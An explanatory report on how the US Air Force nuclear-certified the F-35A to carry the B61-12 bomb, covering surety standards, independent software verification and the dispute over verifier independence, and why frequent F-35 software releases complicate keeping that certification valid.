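# Nuclear certification of the F-35A and the problem of continuous software updates

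## What has to be certified before a fighter may carry a nuclear bomb?

Nuclear certification is the US Air Force's process for deciding whether an aircraft, its software, its support equipment and the people who work with them are fit to handle nuclear weapons. No aircraft may take part in nuclear operations without it. The F-35A fighter completed the process in October 2023, for only the B61-12 bomb and with one version of its software. Because the aircraft is due to receive new software often, it matters exactly what the Air Force certified and how much can change before the certification no longer holds.

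Lockheed Martin builds the F-35A Lightning II, a single-seat stealth fighter that operates from ordinary runways. The United States and several allies fly it, and the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages the programme. Software runs the aircraft's flight controls, sensors and displays. It is also relevant to nuclear certification because it carries the pilot's commands to the weapons.

The B61-12 is a modern version of the B61, an air-dropped nuclear bomb that entered the US inventory in 1968. Its development began in 2012. It is about 12 feet long and weighs 825 pounds, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024). It has a lower explosive yield and better accuracy than earlier versions. The bomb has no motor, and a tail kit with movable fins steers it as it falls. The Air Force chose three aircraft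 to carry it: the F-15E, the B-2 bomber and the F-35A.

A dual-capable aircraft is cleared to deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons. This spares an air force the cost of a separate nuclear fleet, but a jet that spends nearly all its time on conventional work must also satisfy the nuclear rules. Some NATO allies fly dual-capable aircraft too. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), the instruction that governs the whole process, the Air Force may not let anyone else use US nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that their aircraft, equipment and procedures meet the same criteria as its own. The Air Force last amended the instruction on 17 March 2026, mostly to update references and web addresses and add a new tool for tracking submissions.

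### The four surety standards

All the detailed requirements descend from four short standards for nuclear surety, the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The current text is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). In plain words:

1. A weapon caught up in an accident, or thrown overboard in an emergency, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
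2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon without an order from the proper authority.
3. No fault or mishap may prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain access to a weapon or act on it without authority, whether physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to its loss or to any of those same steps.

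Prearming sets up a nuclear weapon so that a later step, such as release from the aircraft, will start the sequence that ends in detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will fire it.

The standards do not demand absolute assurance, because the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event. The Department of the Air Force (2023) sets numerical limits in its general design criteria. The probability that faults will accidentally send a prearm command must stay below one in a million per aircraft over the system's lifetime in normal conditions. The same limit applies, per weapon station, to a bomb falling off while the release system is locked. Once somebody has unlocked the release system, the limit rises to one in a thousand for each unlocking. Engineers calculating these probabilities for an aircraft must assume that someone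 has already entered the code that makes the bomb usable, so they cannot count the device that requires the code as a safeguard.

The Pentagon rewrote the fourth standard in December 2024 to cover digital attack. The older version required only "adequate security". Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording may not be binding yet, because the 2024 instruction postpones any change to the standards until the Pentagon publishes new implementing documents and the services revise their own. The Air Force took a step toward this in January with a policy directive, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), but it still relies on a Pentagon safety manual dated 2014. The rulebook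 for software, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), still had the old fourth standard in the edition on the Air Force's website in July 2026, so people certifying aircraft software are probably still working to the older text.

### Two halves: the design and the people

Certification has two parts. Design certification confirms that the aircraft, its software and its documents meet the nuclear requirements. Operational certification confirms that a unit's people and procedures are fit for the mission. Design certification comes first because a unit cannot undergo its inspection with an aircraft whose design is not yet certified.

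The process starts when the programme office's manager files a statement describing the new system, or the change to an old one, and estimating the effect on nuclear certification. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which runs the certification programme, sends the statement to the bodies responsible for each part, and they decide what evidence they will want. The result is a Certification Requirements Plan that lists every task for that particular aircraft or modification. The tasks for the design half fall under four headings.

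*Compatibility* concerns whether the bomb and aircraft work together physically, electrically and in the conditions the weapon will meet. Much of the testing covers the equipment the aircraft uses to monitor the bomb and send it commands. The Nuclear Weapons Center itself decides whether the two are compatible.

*Nuclear safety design* is about whether the hardware and software obey the design criteria that the Air Force has drawn from the four standards. Here the judge is the Air Force Safety Center, which acts as the independent agency for this step. It can certify a design that falls short of a criterion, provided that the programme has assessed the risk and the right level of management has formally accepted it, and it can attach restrictions. (The certification instruction still refers readers to an older document, AFI 91-103, for this step. The Air Force has since retired that document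 and, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General, moved its content into the software manual.)

*Weapon system safety rules* limit what crews may do with the weapon and when. The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group drafts them after a safety study. A Safety Center appointee chairs the group, and its members come from Air Force headquarters, the commands concerned, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that specialises in weapons of mass destruction. The rules take effect only after an under secretary of defense approves them.

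*Technical orders* are the step-by-step manuals for loading, maintaining, moving and delivering the weapon. The Air Force agency that manages each set of manuals must approve them as complete, accurate and safe.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that designs and builds US nuclear weapons, certifies the B61-12, while the Air Force certifies the aircraft. The Department of Defense describes the interface between the two as a shared responsibility. In practice, Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, maintains a controlled drawing for each pairing of aircraft and bomb that records how compatible they are and under what restrictions.

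Once the design tasks are complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a letter confirming this, and operational certification can then be completed. The command that will fly the mission qualifies its crews and maintainers, screens them through a personnel reliability programme and trains them in nuclear surety. The unit must then earn a "Ready" rating on an initial nuclear surety inspection. The Department of the Air Force considers an aircraft type nuclear certified once it has design certification and one unit has operational certification, but every later unit must pass its own initial inspection. An announcement that a fighter "is certified" therefore means that the design has passed and at least one unit is ready, though other squadrons flying the type may not yet be ready for the mission.

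### Critical signals and the software that can affect them

Much of a fighter's software has nothing to do with the bomb, so engineers find the part that does by following the critical signals. These are commands or data that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or return it to a safe state. They include the code that authorises use, the pilot's consent to prearm, the release command and the command that makes the weapon safe again. The programme office has to trace each signal from the human action that starts it to its effect on the weapon, listing every component along the way and what each one could do to the signal.

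Nuclear critical software is software that can affect a critical signal or block a command that makes the weapon safe. Software is not nuclear critical just because the signal passes through it. For example, when a pilot moves the switch that gives consent to prearm the bomb, one program might read the switch and compose the coded prearm message, and a converter might then translate the message into another digital format. The program that composes the message is nuclear critical because an error there could produce a prearm command that no human gave. The converter has no safety impact on the signal if encryption protects the message and the converter cannot interpret it, because it could then lose or garble the message but not turn it into another valid command. The Department of the Air Force uses much the same example in its software manual. The converter could have a safety impact if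 it also handled the command that makes the bomb safe, because losing that message would itself be dangerous.

This asymmetry runs through the whole manual, and it comes from a distinction between reliability and safety. If the pilot consents to prearm and the software fails to pass the consent on, the bomb stays inert. The mission may fail, but the weapon threatens nobody who was not already in danger, and the Air Force counts the failure as a reliability problem. Now suppose that the software did its job, the bomb is in its prearmed state, and the pilot withdraws consent. If the software has crashed in the meantime and the withdrawal never arrives, the weapon remains ready against the wishes of the person in charge of it. That is a safety problem. (A dud is still a surety problem in the wider sense, because the official definition of surety also rules out any "degradation of weapon effectiveness".)

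The design rules also favor keeping the weapon safe over releasing it. Release must take two distinct human actions that the operator cannot perform by accident, but cancelling it must take only one. The software must give commands that make the weapon safe priority over all other messages, and it must try to send one whenever it detects a failure that calls for it. It may not store the prearm pattern in a directly usable form. It must assemble the pattern only after the operator acts and overwrite it after sending, so that no usable pattern is left in memory for a bug to transmit.

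The manual also suggests that designers can place a small separate device between the main computer and the weapon functions. The device only monitors a regular "keep alive" message and switches off the critical functions if the message stops for too long. A crash then leads to a safe state, so the designers have less to prove about the reliability of the large and complicated main computer.

### Independent checking, and why a certificate names a version

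The Air Force requires software this close to the weapon to be verified by an organisation separate from the developer in management, money and technical work. The programme office picks the verifier, and the Safety Center has to agree. The depth of the check depends on how much the software can affect a critical signal. The developer and verifier may not belong to the same company. The developer also may not take on a former member of the verification team for the same work until three years have passed, or the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer. The verifiers obtain their tools from the original suppliers where they can, and they keep their test methods to themselves so that the developer cannot write software just to pass the tests.

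The independence rules depend on clear wording, which the manual has lacked. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined the March 2020 edition, which applied to the F-35A's verification, and found that it required technical, managerial and financial independence without defining any of these terms. The Air Force clarified some of the rules in August 2022. It then promised a fuller rewrite by April 2025, but the 2022 text was still the published version in July 2026.

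At the end, the verifiers should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. The evidence concerns that exact string of bits, and if the string changes, somebody has to show that the evidence still applies. This is a large part of why certification attaches to a named version of the software and not to "the F-35A" in general.

The software in question is the operational flight program, which runs a military aircraft's flight and mission systems and which developers release in numbered versions. The version number is part of the certified configuration, meaning the exact combination of hardware, software version and documents that a certification covers. For the F-15E, the letter that closed its design certification for the B61-12 in April 2022 and the operational certification letter that followed in August both named Operational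 Flight Program 8.0.1N. The Safety Center certifies a software release as a whole, and it may reject one that arrives with known nuclear safety defects, even with a promise to fix them later.

The Air Force records the results in the Master Nuclear Certification List, a database that is the sole authority on whether a weapon system, piece of equipment, facility or software version is certified. Each entry is labeled either "Design", which means the item has passed only the design half and may not be used in nuclear operations, or "Nuclear", which means both halves are complete. The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list at the end of every month, and units with a nuclear mission must review the changes at least monthly. An entry can also include restrictions, which may apply to a single damaged item identified by its serial number.

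Users can open the list only on a government network with a government credential. Even NATO allies who host the mission receive only an extract, as a spreadsheet. Outsiders have to use audits, letters and official announcements to work out which F-35A software holds the "Nuclear" label.

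## How was the F-35A certified, and which software was it?

The F-35A took five years and seven months to go from a list of certification tasks to full nuclear certification. The verifiers filed their final report on the software 843 days before that certification. Most of the dates below come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's May 2024 evaluation. The date of the last test drops comes from the Arms Control Association's *The F-35A Passes Final Flight Test* (2021), and the last two entries come from Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb*.

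| Date | Step | Days after the verification report |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2018 | Certification Requirements Plan for the F-35A and B61-12 | – |
| 21 June 2021 | Verifiers' final report on Block 30P06.041-US | 0 |
| 21 September 2021 | Last test drops | 92 |
| 13 or 15 October 2021 | Safety Center memorandum alleging a violation of independence | 114 or 116 |
| 6 or 9 December 2021 | Programme office memorandum on an agreed way forward | 168 or 171 |
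| 20 July 2022 | Nuclear safety design certification | 394 |
| 29 September 2022 | Design certification complete | 465 |
| 12 October 2023 | Operational certification, and so full certification | 843 |
| March 2024 | Public announcement | about 1,000 |

Two steps have alternative dates because the Inspector General's report gives inconsistent dates for them. The October 2021 dates may refer to two separate memoranda, since the one dated the 13th went to the F-35 Joint Program Office and the one dated the 15th went to the office of an under secretary of defense.

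### The plan and the version number

The 2018 plan has the control number NWC200708001. In the matching numbers for the F-15E and the B-2, the letters are followed by 201706 and 201508, which look like a year and a month, so the Air Force may have opened the F-35A's file as early as August 2007. That would fit the account of Russ Goemaere, a programme office spokesman, who told Breaking Defense that the effort took more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry organisations.

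The Air Force reissued its certification instruction in January 2020 and its software manual two months later, when the F-35A's certification plan was already in force. Headquarters staff told the Inspector General that only changes with a substantive effect on a system's surety would alter its plan. The Air Force Chief of Safety was stricter in 2024, writing that programmes should adopt new guidance in their plans immediately or negotiate a deviation.

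The software was Block 30P06.041-US, according to the title of the verifiers' report of 21 June 2021. The verifiers wrote that the F-35A's initial nuclear capability would come with this operational flight program. The "US" presumably marks a build for American aircraft. In its memorandum, the Safety Center linked the same version to Lot 14, one of Lockheed Martin's production batches of the jet.

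This is the best public evidence of which software the Air Force certified, but it is not the certificate. The letters that closed design certification for the B-2 and the F-15E included the software version in their titles (P6.2.1 for the B-2). The F-35A's letter of September 2022 was titled "F-35A/B61-12 Nuclear Weapon System", with no version number, and the Air Force has not published its text. The letter came fifteen months after the verification report. If Lockheed Martin had to correct something in the meantime, the certified build could have a slightly different number from the one the verifiers reported on.

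### Two inert bombs over Nevada

The last flight test, which completed testing on the aircraft itself, took place three months after the verification report. Two F-35As operating from Nellis Air Force Base released two B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies, which are inert versions of the bomb, over the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada. According to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Milestone Certification Flight Test Achieved for F-35A* (2021), the pilots released them at different altitudes and airspeeds to clear the range of flight conditions in which the Air Force wants to use the weapon. Heflin, in *F-35A reaches milestone test with refurbished nuclear gravity bombs*, described the test as the first time an operationally representative F-35A had dropped the most realistic test version of the bomb. Analysts from the Defense and Energy Departments then reviewed the data. Neither Heflin nor the programme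 office named the software the jets were running.

A test like this can show that the aircraft and bomb communicate and that the bomb separates cleanly, but it can show very little about rare faults. Two successes in two attempts rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 78 percent. Earlier test flights add to the evidence, but no realistic number of drops could confirm that the chance of an accidental prearm command is below one in a million. The Air Force has to rely for that on analysis of the design and on people reading and testing the code. It therefore mattered a great deal who those people were and what Lockheed Martin let them see.

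### The dispute over independence

About three weeks after the drops, the head of the Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division objected in a memorandum to the way the programme office had run the verification, questioning how it had formed the team and how far the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, had been involved in the team's work.

The verifiers themselves gave the clearest account of Lockheed Martin's involvement. The Safety Center quoted it in a letter of 14 March 2024, which the Inspector General printed at the back of the evaluation. Lockheed Martin had guided the team to the nuclear functions in the software. The team ran its tests in a Lockheed Martin laboratory, where the company's engineers configured and operated the equipment. The company was "reluctant to provide full access to the source code and laboratories", but it supplied the source code for the nuclear role and made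 specialists from each area of the software available for questions. The verifiers wrote that they had kept striving for independence but "had to rely on LM at certain times".

Programme officials told the Inspector General that the Air Force has no F-35A test laboratory, equipment or software of its own, because these are proprietary to the contractor.

Each of these arrangements could let an error through. The verifiers have to find every piece of software that can affect a critical signal, and it is not obvious which pieces can. With only the code that the developer identified as nuclear, they would not have read a routine elsewhere in the flight program that could accidentally corrupt a critical signal. They also could not have rebuilt the whole program and compared it with the delivered copy. In the laboratory, whoever configures a test rig controls which build it runs and which faults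 it simulates, so verifiers who cannot operate the rig themselves have to trust the engineers who can.

The Inspector General nevertheless concluded that the team had stayed independent of both the contractor and the programme office, and that the verification had followed the rules. The evaluators interviewed the verifiers and programme officials, compared the team's results with two other safety analyses, and confirmed that the team had signed a statement of its independence. The rules did not define independence or specify whether verifiers could use a contractor's laboratory, staff or software.

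The Safety Center disputed this conclusion when it saw the draft. Colonel Andrew Lazar, by then chief of the Weapons Safety Division, agreed that the Air Force had eventually certified the aircraft in accordance with all its instructions and manuals. But he wrote that the team had not stayed independent throughout and that the verification had not followed the Certification Requirements Plan. He proposed that the report describe the work as not *initially* compliant and as having needed the Safety Center's intervention to comply.

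The Inspector General rejected the change, saying that the Safety Center had supplied no documents showing a breach of any instruction or manual, that a certification plan is not a regulation, and that there was no evidence of a departure from the plan in any case. It also said that the details of the aircraft's verification were outside the scope of the evaluation, which is odd because the finding it was defending was about how independent the verifiers had been.

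The two offices hardly disagree about the facts. The verifiers' own admissions support the Safety Center's position, because they describe a team that depended on the company whose work it was checking. The Inspector General had the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the team broke the rules, since it is hard to prove a violation of a term that nobody has defined. But for the same reason, a finding of compliance shows little more than that the team broke no written rule. The evaluators mostly confirmed that each certification task had a document with the right signature and date, and they did not assess whether the technical work was correct. Their report is good evidence that the Air Force completed the process, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the verification.

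In December 2021 the manager for the F-35's mission systems recorded a way forward agreed between the programme office and the Safety Center, and in July 2022 the Safety Center accepted the verification and issued its safety design letter. The published record does not show what happened in those seven months. The verifiers may have repeated some tests without the contractor's help, or the programme office may only have improved the paperwork.

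### What the redactions hide

The Pentagon removed parts of the evaluation as Controlled Unclassified Information, a category for material that is not secret but that the government may withhold. The redaction that matters most to this dispute is in the list of the Safety Center's three objections, where only the opening words of the third are readable: "The prime contractor changed the F-35A". A footnote to that item defines a "finding" as any potential failure, discrepancy or shortfall that the verifiers identified. The Inspector General later recommended clearer rules for recording and coordinating software changes during verification. Together, these details suggest that Lockheed Martin altered the software while the verifiers were still examining it, perhaps to fix problems they had found. This is a guess, since the rest of the sentence is blacked out. If it is right, the objection was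 serious, because evidence about one build does not automatically apply to the next.

The Pentagon also withheld the memorandum's conclusion, the number of certification tasks for each aircraft and the full list of those tasks. Readers therefore know that the Air Force completed every item on the F-35A's plan, but not what most of the items were. The public text is also missing a summary of an earlier audit on the certification of the system that aircraft use to monitor and control nuclear weapons.

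The redactions are inconsistent. A passage about the effects of the unclear rules is mostly blacked out, yet the summary at the front states that they could lead to invalid or incomplete verification, or to incorrect certification of a current or future aircraft or missile. The most revealing lines in the document, the verifiers' admissions about their reliance on Lockheed Martin, are left unredacted even though they come from a report with the same restrictive marking.

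### The recommendations are still open

The Inspector General asked for a new edition of the software manual that would explain how to select a verification team, define independence, set conditions for using a contractor's laboratory, and specify how to handle software changes during verification. The Air Force agreed to all of it.

The Department of the Air Force had already issued clarifications in August 2022, 20 days after the Safety Center accepted the F-35A's verification, and a guidance memorandum followed in June 2023. The full rewrite has taken much longer. The Air Force scheduled publication for "31 Apr 25", a date that does not exist, and the rewrite was still unfinished in June 2025. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reported that more than 80 specialists from government and industry had met for three days to work on it, and that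 publication should follow later that year.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed the recommendations as still open on 30 September 2025 and gave 15 June 2026 as the new estimated completion date. The Inspector General will close them only after checking a published manual that contains the changes, so they must still have been open in July 2026, when the 2022 text had yet to be replaced. Anyone verifying a later F-35A release under the published manual would still lack the full rewrite that the Air Force had promised after the first release.

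### From the design letter to the announcement

The F-35A's design certification was complete on 29 September 2022. The Air Force finished operational certification 378 days later, on 12 October 2023, ahead of the January 2024 date that the United States had promised its NATO allies. The same step had taken only 103 days for the F-15E in 2022. One likely reason for the difference is that the F-15E already had a nuclear role, while the F-35A, as Goemaere told Breaking Defense, was the first new platform to achieve nuclear certification since the early 1990s.

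The Joint Program Office confirmed this publicly only in March 2024, which is why many accounts give the wrong year. The Inspector General's May 2024 evaluation can also mislead. It describes the F-15E as the only one of the three aircraft with full certification, because evidence gathering had ended in October 2023.

Accounts also differed on which half of the process the news referred to. Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that the F-35A had now passed design certification and that operational training would start in Europe. Goemaere told Breaking Defense that F-35As at designated units held both certifications. The design certification was by then 17 months old. Kristensen may still have been right about the units in Europe, since each unit has to pass its own inspection.

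The certification does not extend to the F-35B, which can land vertically, or the carrier-based F-35C.

### Is 30P06 a Block 4 release?

Block 4 is the F-35's current modernisation programme of new weapons, sensors and software. After the 2021 drops, Janes' *F-35 completes nuclear flight trials* reported that the B61-12 capability was due to arrive with Block 4 and its plan for continuous releases. In March 2024 an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the aircraft does not need the Block 4 upgrades to use the bomb. The War Zone noted that this contradicted some earlier reports, and called it good news given the delays to Block 4 and to Technology Refresh 3, the newer computing hardware that Block 4 needs.

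The two accounts may be compatible. The Air Force was answering a question about what the weapon requires. Whether the programme office counts 30P06 as a Block 4 release is a question of labelling, which the published certification documents do not settle. A release could include the first few Block 4 features alongside the nuclear functions without the bomb needing any of those features.

The Air Force's statement implies that delays to Block 4 need not hold up the nuclear mission, but not that an F-35A can receive later Block 4 software and remain certified. The spokesperson also said that the bomb is compatible with any F-35 certified as a dual-capable aircraft, which is nearly circular because that certification depends on the aircraft's configuration.

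### What 843 days means for software that is due to be replaced

Of the 843 days, the first 394 ran from the verification report to the safety design letter, the next 71 to the end of design certification, and the last 378 to the end of operational certification. Lockheed Martin must have finished writing most of the code before the verification report, so the software was more than two years old when a unit could first use it for the nuclear mission.

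If certification takes two years, a developer that releases a new version every six months would release four more in that time, and one that releases a version every year would release two. At either rate, the certified version would be out of date before its certification was complete. The F-35's actual release rate may differ from these examples.

The 843 days covered the first nuclear certification of a new aircraft, so the Air Force also had to finish the drop tests, write safety rules and manuals, and get a unit through its inspection. Much of that work would not have to be repeated for a new software version, so 843 days is not a good estimate of the time needed to certify each update. The dispute over independence may also have added time. About nine months passed between the Safety Center's memorandum and its acceptance of the verification, but other certification work was going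 on in the same months and nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

Even the shorter parts of the process are too long for frequent software releases, and the F-35A finished ahead of the Air Force's schedule. If a later version had to repeat only the first part, from the verifiers' report to the safety letter, and did so in half the time, it would still need more than six months. The Air Force therefore has to keep its nuclear-tasked jets on older software than the rest of the fleet, or find a way to show that most of the old evidence still holds for the new version.

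## How often does the F-35's software change?

The difficulty of that choice depends on how quickly the rest of the fleet gets new software. The F-35 programme once planned a release every six months, but actual releases have been much less regular. Two recent ones came eight months apart, and the next took more than three years.

### From large blocks to six-month increments

The Pentagon set the F-35's original requirements in 2000 and finished the last phase of the original development programme in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The software had grown in large blocks, ending with Block 3F. In a large block, functions that are ready early have to wait for the slowest one, and testers face so many changes at once that they struggle to trace a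 new fault to the change that caused it.

Block 4's upgrades, which include radar improvements and collision avoidance, are partly a response to threats that have appeared since 2000. Under a plan called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery, developers were meant to add a few functions at a time and send the fleet an improved version every six months.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), wrote in its fiscal year 2020 report that the six-month process "is not working". Changes meant to add a function or fix a defect often made the software unstable or harmed some other function.

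The interval between releases then grew. By early 2025 the programme was planning yearly releases but taking 18 months over each, according to testers cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. In December 2023 Congress had told the Pentagon to manage Block 4 as a subprogramme with its own cost, schedule and performance targets. In March 2024 the Pentagon replaced Continuous Capability Development and Delivery with this arrangement.

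Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who has run the Joint Program Office since July 2025, told senators that the programme was moving from "event-driven" releases to "predictable, time-based" ones (*Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, 2026). An event-driven release goes out when its planned functions work, however long that takes, while a time-based release goes out on a set date without any functions that are not ready. Masiello did not give the new interval, but he described one upgrade in 2025 and another due in summer 2026, which suggests about a year.

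Block 4 has also become smaller, later and more expensive. In 2018 the programme expected to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026, but it now expects to deliver a reduced set in 2031 at the earliest. The estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, before the programme cut the content. Masiello put the current total at 55 capabilities. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), he said that the programme had fielded 22 of the original requirements, a third of the 66 due by that year.

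### How to read a version number

F-35 software versions have names such as 30R08.041. The first two digits show which computers the software runs on. The 30 series is for the older Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2) hardware, and the 40 series is for Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), which has new main processors, more memory and a new cockpit display. The digits after the letter give the release, and those after the point give the iteration, one of the successive builds that developers give testers before a release is ready. A third digit after the point seems to mark an unplanned build.

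The programme also plans version 41R01, which will add electronic warfare functions that depend on further new hardware, starting with production lot 19.

The public documents do not define the letters. R presumably means "release". S evidently marks simulator software, since DOT&E uses "30S08" for the simulated aircraft that matches 30R08. The P in 30P06.041-US, the version that the nuclear verifiers reported on, could stand for "production", but that would not explain how P versions differ from R versions, because DOT&E lists the R versions under the heading "Production Software Version".

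The numbers after the letter match a build that DOT&E lists, 30R06.041, which was the sixth of seven iterations of the 30R06 release. If P and R label much the same code, the verifiers examined the next-to-last build, and conventional squadrons may have received 30R06.042 from the start.

### Software releases and mission data files

New data can also change how the jet behaves. When an F-35 picks up a radar signal, its software compares the signal with a library of known ones to identify its source. This library and other threat information are in mission data files, which specialists can rewrite without changing the operational flight program. The jet may need only new data to recognize an unfamiliar enemy radar, but it needs new code to use a new weapon.

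Mission data can therefore change much faster than software. Defense-Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin projects F-35 Block 4 modernization and TR-3 rollout into 2032* refers to monthly reprogramming cycles, although one trade article is weak evidence for the interval. Two jets with the same software version but different mission data could identify the same signal differently, so a count of software releases understates how often the aircraft's behaviour changes. Some of the urgency about new threats also does not apply to software releases, because mission data can be updated separately.

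### Three releases, planned and actual

The best public record of how often the software changes is *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It compares the last three releases for TR-2 aircraft through September 2025.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release to the fleet | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
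| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released |
| Months from first flight to release | 13 | 13 | More than 45 |
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| All planned capabilities delivered? | Yes | No | No |

Even the planned dates are 13 and 10 months apart, so the programme had abandoned the six-month interval by then. 30R06 came five months late. 30R07 came on time, but it took more than twice the planned number of iterations and left out some of its planned capabilities. Time-based releases may turn out similarly, because they meet their dates by cutting content.

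The real failure was 30R08, which the fleet still did not have 40 months after 30R07. The operational testers stopped work on it in February 2024 because of critical defects and poor stability, and resumed only limited testing that October. DOT&E said it was "predominantly unusable" for further operational testing during most of fiscal 2025. (The phrase describes 30R08, which runs on TR-2, although Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied it to TR-3.) A usable build reached the testers in September 2025.

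During those years, the developers produced thirteen iterations of the code in 45 months, or about one every three and a half months, but these versions were not good enough to send to the fleet.

The delays to Block 4 kept the nuclear-certified software closer to the current version than anyone had planned. By October 2023, the fleet had received only one newer release, 30R07, instead of the four or so that a six-month schedule would have produced.

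DOT&E wrote that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, but Masiello told senators that "last year's upgrade" had delivered seven Block 4 capabilities. Both could be right if the upgrade reached the fleet in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year had ended. They may also be counting different things, since a programme office can count a capability once the software contains it, while testers want to see it work in something like combat.

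### Old functions that stopped working

During fiscal 2025, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration testing (checking that the parts work together) and regression testing (checking that changes have not broken existing functions). It had described the same problem five years earlier.

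Defects that appear in service are harder to count than those the testers found before release. When the mission systems become unstable in flight, the pilot may have to reset them, and DOT&E warned that having to do so in combat could have severe consequences. The F-35's maintenance record system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them, so the official reliability figures miss many of the failures.

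The programme also lacks the means to test thoroughly. Operational testers need eight working aircraft for most missions, and aircraft break down often enough that the programme must plan and pay for twelve. Testers have to run large battles against modern air defences in a simulator, where the software model lags behind the aircraft. The Air Force and Navy do not expect approval to use the 30R08 model for operational tests until fiscal 2027, about four years after the planned release date. After that, the programme has money for only two more simulator releases in the current Block 4 effort.

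### The year without deliveries

The move to TR-3 hardware caused the worst delay. The programme planned to have the $1.9 billion upgrade ready in April 2023 (Defense One, 2025). The new hardware and software had their first test flight only about three months before that date (Losey, 2023), and Lockheed Martin was by then already building jets for the upgrade.

The programme first wanted the new TR-3 computers to do what the old ones already did, so it moved the functions of 30R07 to them as version 40R01 and planned to move those of 30R08 as 40R02. This proved difficult. The main processor's design was immature, and the supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. The software was unstable on the ground and in the air, with faults in the radar and the cockpit displays, and test pilots found that it did not start up reliably. A new set of cameras and infrared sensors, which gives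 the pilot a view all round the aircraft and warns of missiles, was also late.

In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s. Lockheed Martin kept building them and parked them at its own facilities. Programme officials told the GAO that having more than 100 jets parked there would be too risky. In July 2024 the military began accepting them with what DOT&E calls a "truncated" version of the software. To make it stable, the programme had disabled some combat functions that TR-2 jets already had. The new aircraft could be used for pilot training but not for combat.

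General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned that month, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*). A second interim version followed in August. Lockheed Martin credited it with a "robust combat training capability" in a financial filing that FlightGlobal quoted.

The Pentagon withheld about $5 million of the payment for each jet, to be released in steps "as combat capability is delivered", as quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon keeping $5M per jet until Lockheed finishes F-35 upgrade* (2024). By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 TR-3 jets that were not combat-capable, including all those from long-term storage. At $5 million each, the withheld payments would come to about $870 million.

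The penalty was weaker than it looks, because the programme also changed the contract to let Lockheed Martin earn other money it was about to lose. The company was going to miss most of its bonuses for on-time delivery. The programme redirected more than $100 million of them to better software laboratories, and over $100 million more to TR-3 repairs, hardware and test equipment, and the late sensor system. This made some sense, since a shortage of laboratory capacity was part of the problem, but the GAO objected that it gave the contractor a second chance at fees it had failed to earn. Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before.

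### Is TR-3 ready for combat now?

Lockheed Martin has declared the work finished more than once. In June 2025, its executives said they believed the TR-3 software was complete, with one combat capability left to validate (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Joint Program Office had not confirmed this a month later (Defense One, 2025). In January 2026, Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) announced "the completion of TR-3" and a record 191 deliveries, many of them jets left over from earlier years.

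DOT&E contradicts the company for most of that period. It counted 158 TR-3 aircraft delivered by the end of September 2025, apparently only to the US services, and wrote that no US service had received a combat-capable one. The programme office had designated versions 40R01 and 40R02 unsuitable for operational testing, and DOT&E expected that testing to start with the next version, 40R03.

The most recent official statement on TR-3's status seems to be Masiello's, from June 2026. When a senator asked him for the three main reasons why F-35s are not fully mission capable, he first named functions that depend on software, but said that TR-3 itself was "not a degrader" and was "mission capable". An aircraft is mission capable if it can fly and perform at least one of its assigned missions, and fully mission capable only if it can perform all of them. A jet could therefore fit the general's description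 and still lack important combat functions. His answer also does not mean that the new software has passed operational testing.

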